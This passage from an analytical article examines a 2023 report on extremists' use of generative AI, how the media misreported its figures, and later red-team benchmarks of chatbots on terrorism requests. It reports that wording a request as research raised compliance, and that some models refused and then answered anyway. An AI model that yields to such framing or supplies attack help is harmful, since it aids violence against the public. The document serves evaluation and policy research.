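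None of this contradicts the 1.3% figure. Sibley and Bowes measured how much of certain accounts' output was AI-made, while the 2026 researchers went looking for AI content and found it in many places. ISD's researchers searched for attackers' names and followed TikTok's recommendations, a method that works well for finding such videos but doesn't show what share of jihadist posts they make up. AI use very probably grew between early 2025 and late 2026, given how many ordinary people took up the same video templates, but nobody has repeated the British count to show by how much.

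There is less evidence for the two categories about audiences. Supporters use AI to translate, as the subtitled Islamic State editorial of May 2025 showed, but Wells saw little sign that propagandists were reaching new audiences more effectively.

Hadley's statements about automated accounts differ. In June 2024, Hadley told WIRED, in remarks that Tech Against Terrorism reproduced, that extremists were already using AI to create and manage bots with fake accounts. A year later, Hadley described networks of AI-run accounts as a threat "down the line". Such networks are feasible. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* covers fewer than 400 largely automated accounts, not specifically extremist ones, that together drew more than 4.5 billion views, and some of them escaped TikTok's moderation for months. The jihadist videos in ISD's study drew about a thousandth as many views.

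## How was the report received, and what work with platforms followed?

WIRED covered the report in November 2023 under the headline "Here's How Violent Extremists Are Exploiting Generative AI Tools", leading with the danger to hash sharing. The Jerusalem Post retold WIRED's story the same month and quoted Hadley's warning that large-scale image manipulation "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution". The report presents that danger only as a possibility.

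The retelling also introduced mistakes. It described hash databases as lists of known extremists, when they hold fingerprints of files. It presented the Islamic State privacy guide, the al-Qaeda posters and the far-right meme guide as content that had begun to evade platforms' defences, though the report documents no such evasion.

### Five thousand in all, or five thousand a week?

According to WIRED, the analysts were finding about 5,000 AI-generated items each week, but the report gives a little over 5,000 as the total they had archived.

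Both figures later appeared elsewhere. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* used the weekly figure but described the 5,000 items as "created weekly" instead of found. That turned one team's count into an estimate of extremists' worldwide output, which nobody had measured. DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* used the archived total and kept the report's caveat that it was a small fraction of a year's material.

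The weekly figure of 5,000 cannot be the rate at which the archive grew for long. At that rate, the analysts would have added some 35,000 items between WIRED's story and the end of 2023, but the organisation gave a total of only "over 20,000" in 2024.

The two numbers may measure different things, since analysts see many items that they don't archive, including repeated copies. The weekly figure could also describe an unusual few weeks, since Hadley spoke of a sudden surge in AI-made content around the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October. Or someone may have mistaken a total for a weekly rate, which would explain why both numbers are 5,000. Neither the organisation's announcement of the report nor its later explainer gives a weekly rate, so the archived total is safer to quote.

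### What specialists made of it

Researchers who study terrorism read the report more calmly. In the March 2024 study, Wells used the cases to illustrate what extremists might do, not as a measure of how much they were doing. Wells shared the concern about hashes and thought it more worrying than the prospect of better posters. In Wells's view, though, most of the other uses would only help terrorists do things they could already do. Terrorists would also weigh a tool's cost, difficulty and fit with their ideology before adopting it, so its capabilities alone were a poor guide to how quickly it would spread.

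Wells also doubted that chatbots would be much use for planning attacks, because they often made things up, a serious drawback for anyone relying on them for instructions. The objection was reasonable in early 2024, but tests of newer models have weakened it.

Criezis started from the privacy guide and the transcribed speech, then studied 286 images. The study covers some of what the report leaves out, such as how other supporters reacted. Some complained that the AI images were un-Islamic, and the most prolific maker later posted mostly flags, possibly in response. In about 22% of the images, the Islamic State flag was blurred or covered with a sticker. Criezis found that this maker widely hid the flag on Instagram and Facebook but posted clear versions on Pinterest and Pixiv. Covering a flag by hand is a much cruder way to avoid moderation than the AI-made variants that worried WIRED's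 readers.

### The Microsoft pilot

Tech Against Terrorism announced its main project with a large technology company in the same week as WIRED's story. It would work with Microsoft to test whether AI could find terrorist content that nobody had catalogued. The two announced the project on the eve of the Christchurch Call summit in Paris on 10 November 2023. The Christchurch Call is a set of voluntary commitments that Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president Emmanuel Macron launched after the 2019 mosque attack.

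Tech Against Terrorism agreed to give Microsoft access to the TCAP, its archive of verified terrorist material. The partners would use the archive to assess and improve Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that looks for harmful text, images and video. The improved tool would flag suspicious items for a person to review. The tool would first be used within the TCAP. If it proved effective, small platforms and non-profits could get access through Tech Against Terrorism.

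Such a tool would not depend on hashes, and Hadley listed content made with generative AI among the things it might detect.

The partners planned to check statistically whether the tool was biased, how much terrorist content it missed and how often it flagged harmless material. They also planned to assess its effect on human rights. They hoped AI would be better than fixed rules at distinguishing posts that promote extremism from posts that oppose it, since both often show the same flags and faces.

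The partners can use the archive of verified terrorist content to find what the tool misses, but to measure how often it raises false alarms, they would also need harmless material that looks similar, such as news footage or protest art. The TCAP's material is mostly official and Islamist, whereas most of the report's examples came from unofficial supporters and neo-Nazis. A tool could therefore score well on the archive and still do badly on the kind of propaganda that people were making with AI.

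The two organisations promised a briefing on their first findings within six months, or by about May 2024. No published briefing has been found, nor any announcement that small platforms received the tool. Tech Against Terrorism did not mention the pilot when it announced new projects in August 2025 and July 2026. This does not mean the pilot failed, since the partners may have shared the results privately, or Microsoft may have used them in its product without saying so. But outsiders cannot tell how accurate the tool was.

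At the summit, Ardern cited the Microsoft project as an example of how AI could help counter terrorism. OpenAI, Anthropic, the chat service Discord and the video site Vimeo joined the Call that day. The participants declared it "inevitable" that terrorists would turn advanced AI into a weapon if there were no safeguards. The report had come out only days earlier, and there is no sign that it led the AI companies to join. Membership also committed them to little that outsiders could check, since the Call has "virtually no reporting requirements", according to Axios.

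### More hash sharing

In August 2025, nearly two years after warning that AI could make hash matching obsolete, Tech Against Terrorism announced a partnership with Videntifier that extended its own hash sharing (Tech Against Terrorism, 2025). Videntifier's Nexus platform helps websites and police forces recognise illegal images and videos. The partnership gave Nexus users access to Tech Against Terrorism's list of more than 200,000 hashes, so they could check uploads for terrorist content and other kinds of illegal material in one place, which the organisation described as a first.

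The decision is consistent with the warning, since hash matching still works on the many copies that nobody has remade. A small site is also more likely to check one combined list than several separate ones. But the announcement doesn't give the number of Nexus users, and no later figure shows how many matches the partnership has produced.

### From propaganda to the models themselves

The 2023 report covers what extremists made with AI. By 2026, Tech Against Terrorism was testing AI models by asking them for help with terrorism and grading the replies. Heath (2026) notes in *Closing the Gap* that the organisation had already outlined plans in 2023 for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

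The organisation launched its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the first run covered 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. Each prompt was a single English question with no follow-up, and together they covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, says the list has 152 kinds and adds that 23 of the models could be downloaded, while the other four ran only on their developers' systems.

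The testers wanted to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond an ordinary web search. For the same request, they ran automated searches to gather what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, then graded the difference between those results and the model's answer. This is a better measure than counting refusals, because an answer can be useless even when the model doesn't refuse. But a poor search would make every chatbot look more dangerous.

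The models fully refused 57% of the time. About a third of the responses gave usable uplift, so roughly one in ten did neither. In 15% of responses, the model first refused, then supplied the content anyway.

The testers worded each request with an openly harmful aim, with no stated aim, and as research. Models complied with 17% of the openly harmful requests and 42% of the research ones, though the technical content was identical. Refusals that depend on users admitting bad intentions offer little protection from people willing to lie.

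Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or buying guns. Nine of the 27 models still gave at least one accurate, usable answer on a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive subject, so Wells's point about made-up information is no longer very reassuring.

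Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a downloadable model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. This ranking is less certain than the overall result because each model gave few answers: about 90 if all received the same questions, or little more than one for every combination of misuse and stated purpose. With so few, chance alone could move a model's score by about ten percentage points in either direction, compared with about two points for all the answers together.

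Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because real users can rephrase a question and try again. That is right about persistence, but the argument doesn't extend to the 125 or so kinds of misuse that the testers left out, since nobody knows whether models handle those better or worse. Testing single answers also leaves out one of the developers' defences, because a company that runs its own model can notice a suspicious user and close the account.

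### What difference does the help make?

DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) asked several specialists about the results. As happened with the 5,000 items, the article repeats figures but misstates what they measure. Its introduction says that about a third of chatbots might help extremists, but the benchmark found uplift in about a third of answers. It also says the research wording raised the share of usable answers from 32% to 42%, but the 42% measures compliance, and the comparable figure is 17%.

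The specialists' views were more cautious than those in the introduction. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expected more attacks to involve AI but did not expect AI to make attacks more frequent or more successful. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, saw no clear evidence that AI was creating more terrorists. Klein was more concerned that chatbots could speed up radicalisation already under way by agreeing with a person's grievances.

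Hadley concedes that a determined person can find most of the information elsewhere, but thinks the models make this faster and easier and, above all, offer "a bomb-making coach" instead of a manual. Coaching may well be the greater danger, but the July benchmark did not test it because the testers asked no follow-up questions.

The organisation also keeps a tracker of real incidents. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports the organisation's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Such cases show that attackers consult chatbots, but the deaths linked to AI might still have happened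 if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

The organisation calls its benchmark the first built specifically to test for terrorist misuse. Heath agrees, but also describes two earlier academic tests. Researchers at West Point sent 2,250 requests to five platforms in 2024, and the 2025 project XGuard, which Heath also calls a benchmark, used 3,840 prompts about recruitment, propaganda and attacks. Both found that safeguards often failed. Tech Against Terrorism's main additions are a comparison with web search and a plan to repeat the test.

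Such a test could fill a gap. Heath, who has worked as a red teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic, found that both companies ban terrorist use and cover extremism in some of their model testing. But neither company's main risk framework treats terrorism as a separate danger, and Google DeepMind's doesn't either. The frameworks concentrate on areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a request for help with a knife attack can fall outside them.

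### The October round and the replies

The second round was much larger. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the organisation had rated more than 130 models on hundreds of requests and that three in five had failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject.

That is a strict rule. A model with a 1% chance of answering each such question would have about a 63% chance of failing after 100 of them. There is good reason to be strict, since one answer could be enough for an attacker. But the rule means that "three in five" measures something very different from July's "a third", so the rise does not show that models became less safe. The sample also included models whose safeguards other people had removed, all of which failed, so 60% is not the failure rate of the chatbots most people use.

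Kitson (2026) rounded the 60% up in the headline, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. The article also gives the organisation's proposals: impartial safety standards, safeguards that are harder to remove and limits on distributing modified models.

Meta replied that it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal uses. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing downloadable models, said that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, but warned that some of the proposals could undermine open research. Researchers modify open models for many legitimate reasons, and a limit on distribution could affect them too. Neither reply, as reported in The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), disputes the results.

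The organisation found no evidence that extremist groups were using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is hard to reconcile with the New Delhi case, since the July test included OpenAI's models. The October finding may concern particular versions, or mainly the downloadable models, but the news accounts do not explain the discrepancy.

The 2023 report does not show that terrorist groups avoid AI. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and early 2026. They said they had begun using AI years earlier. Former fighters may misdate or exaggerate what they did, but analysts who watch public channels from London could easily miss a group that uses a chatbot in private.

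Tech Against Terrorism designs the benchmark, runs it and publicises the results. It paid for the first run itself, so no outside funder influenced the findings. But it sells services to technology companies, recommends that specialists in particular threats build such tests, and has offered to work with developers on testing models before release. Alarming results make that offer more attractive, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

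On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked, according to Juelich. Claude had ranked among the safest models in July, so a high ranking does not mean that a model always refuses. The Christchurch Call Foundation is also developing a benchmark with the non-profit Digital Public Square. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* explains that the benchmark simulates whole conversations, which would come closer to testing Hadley's worry about a coach.
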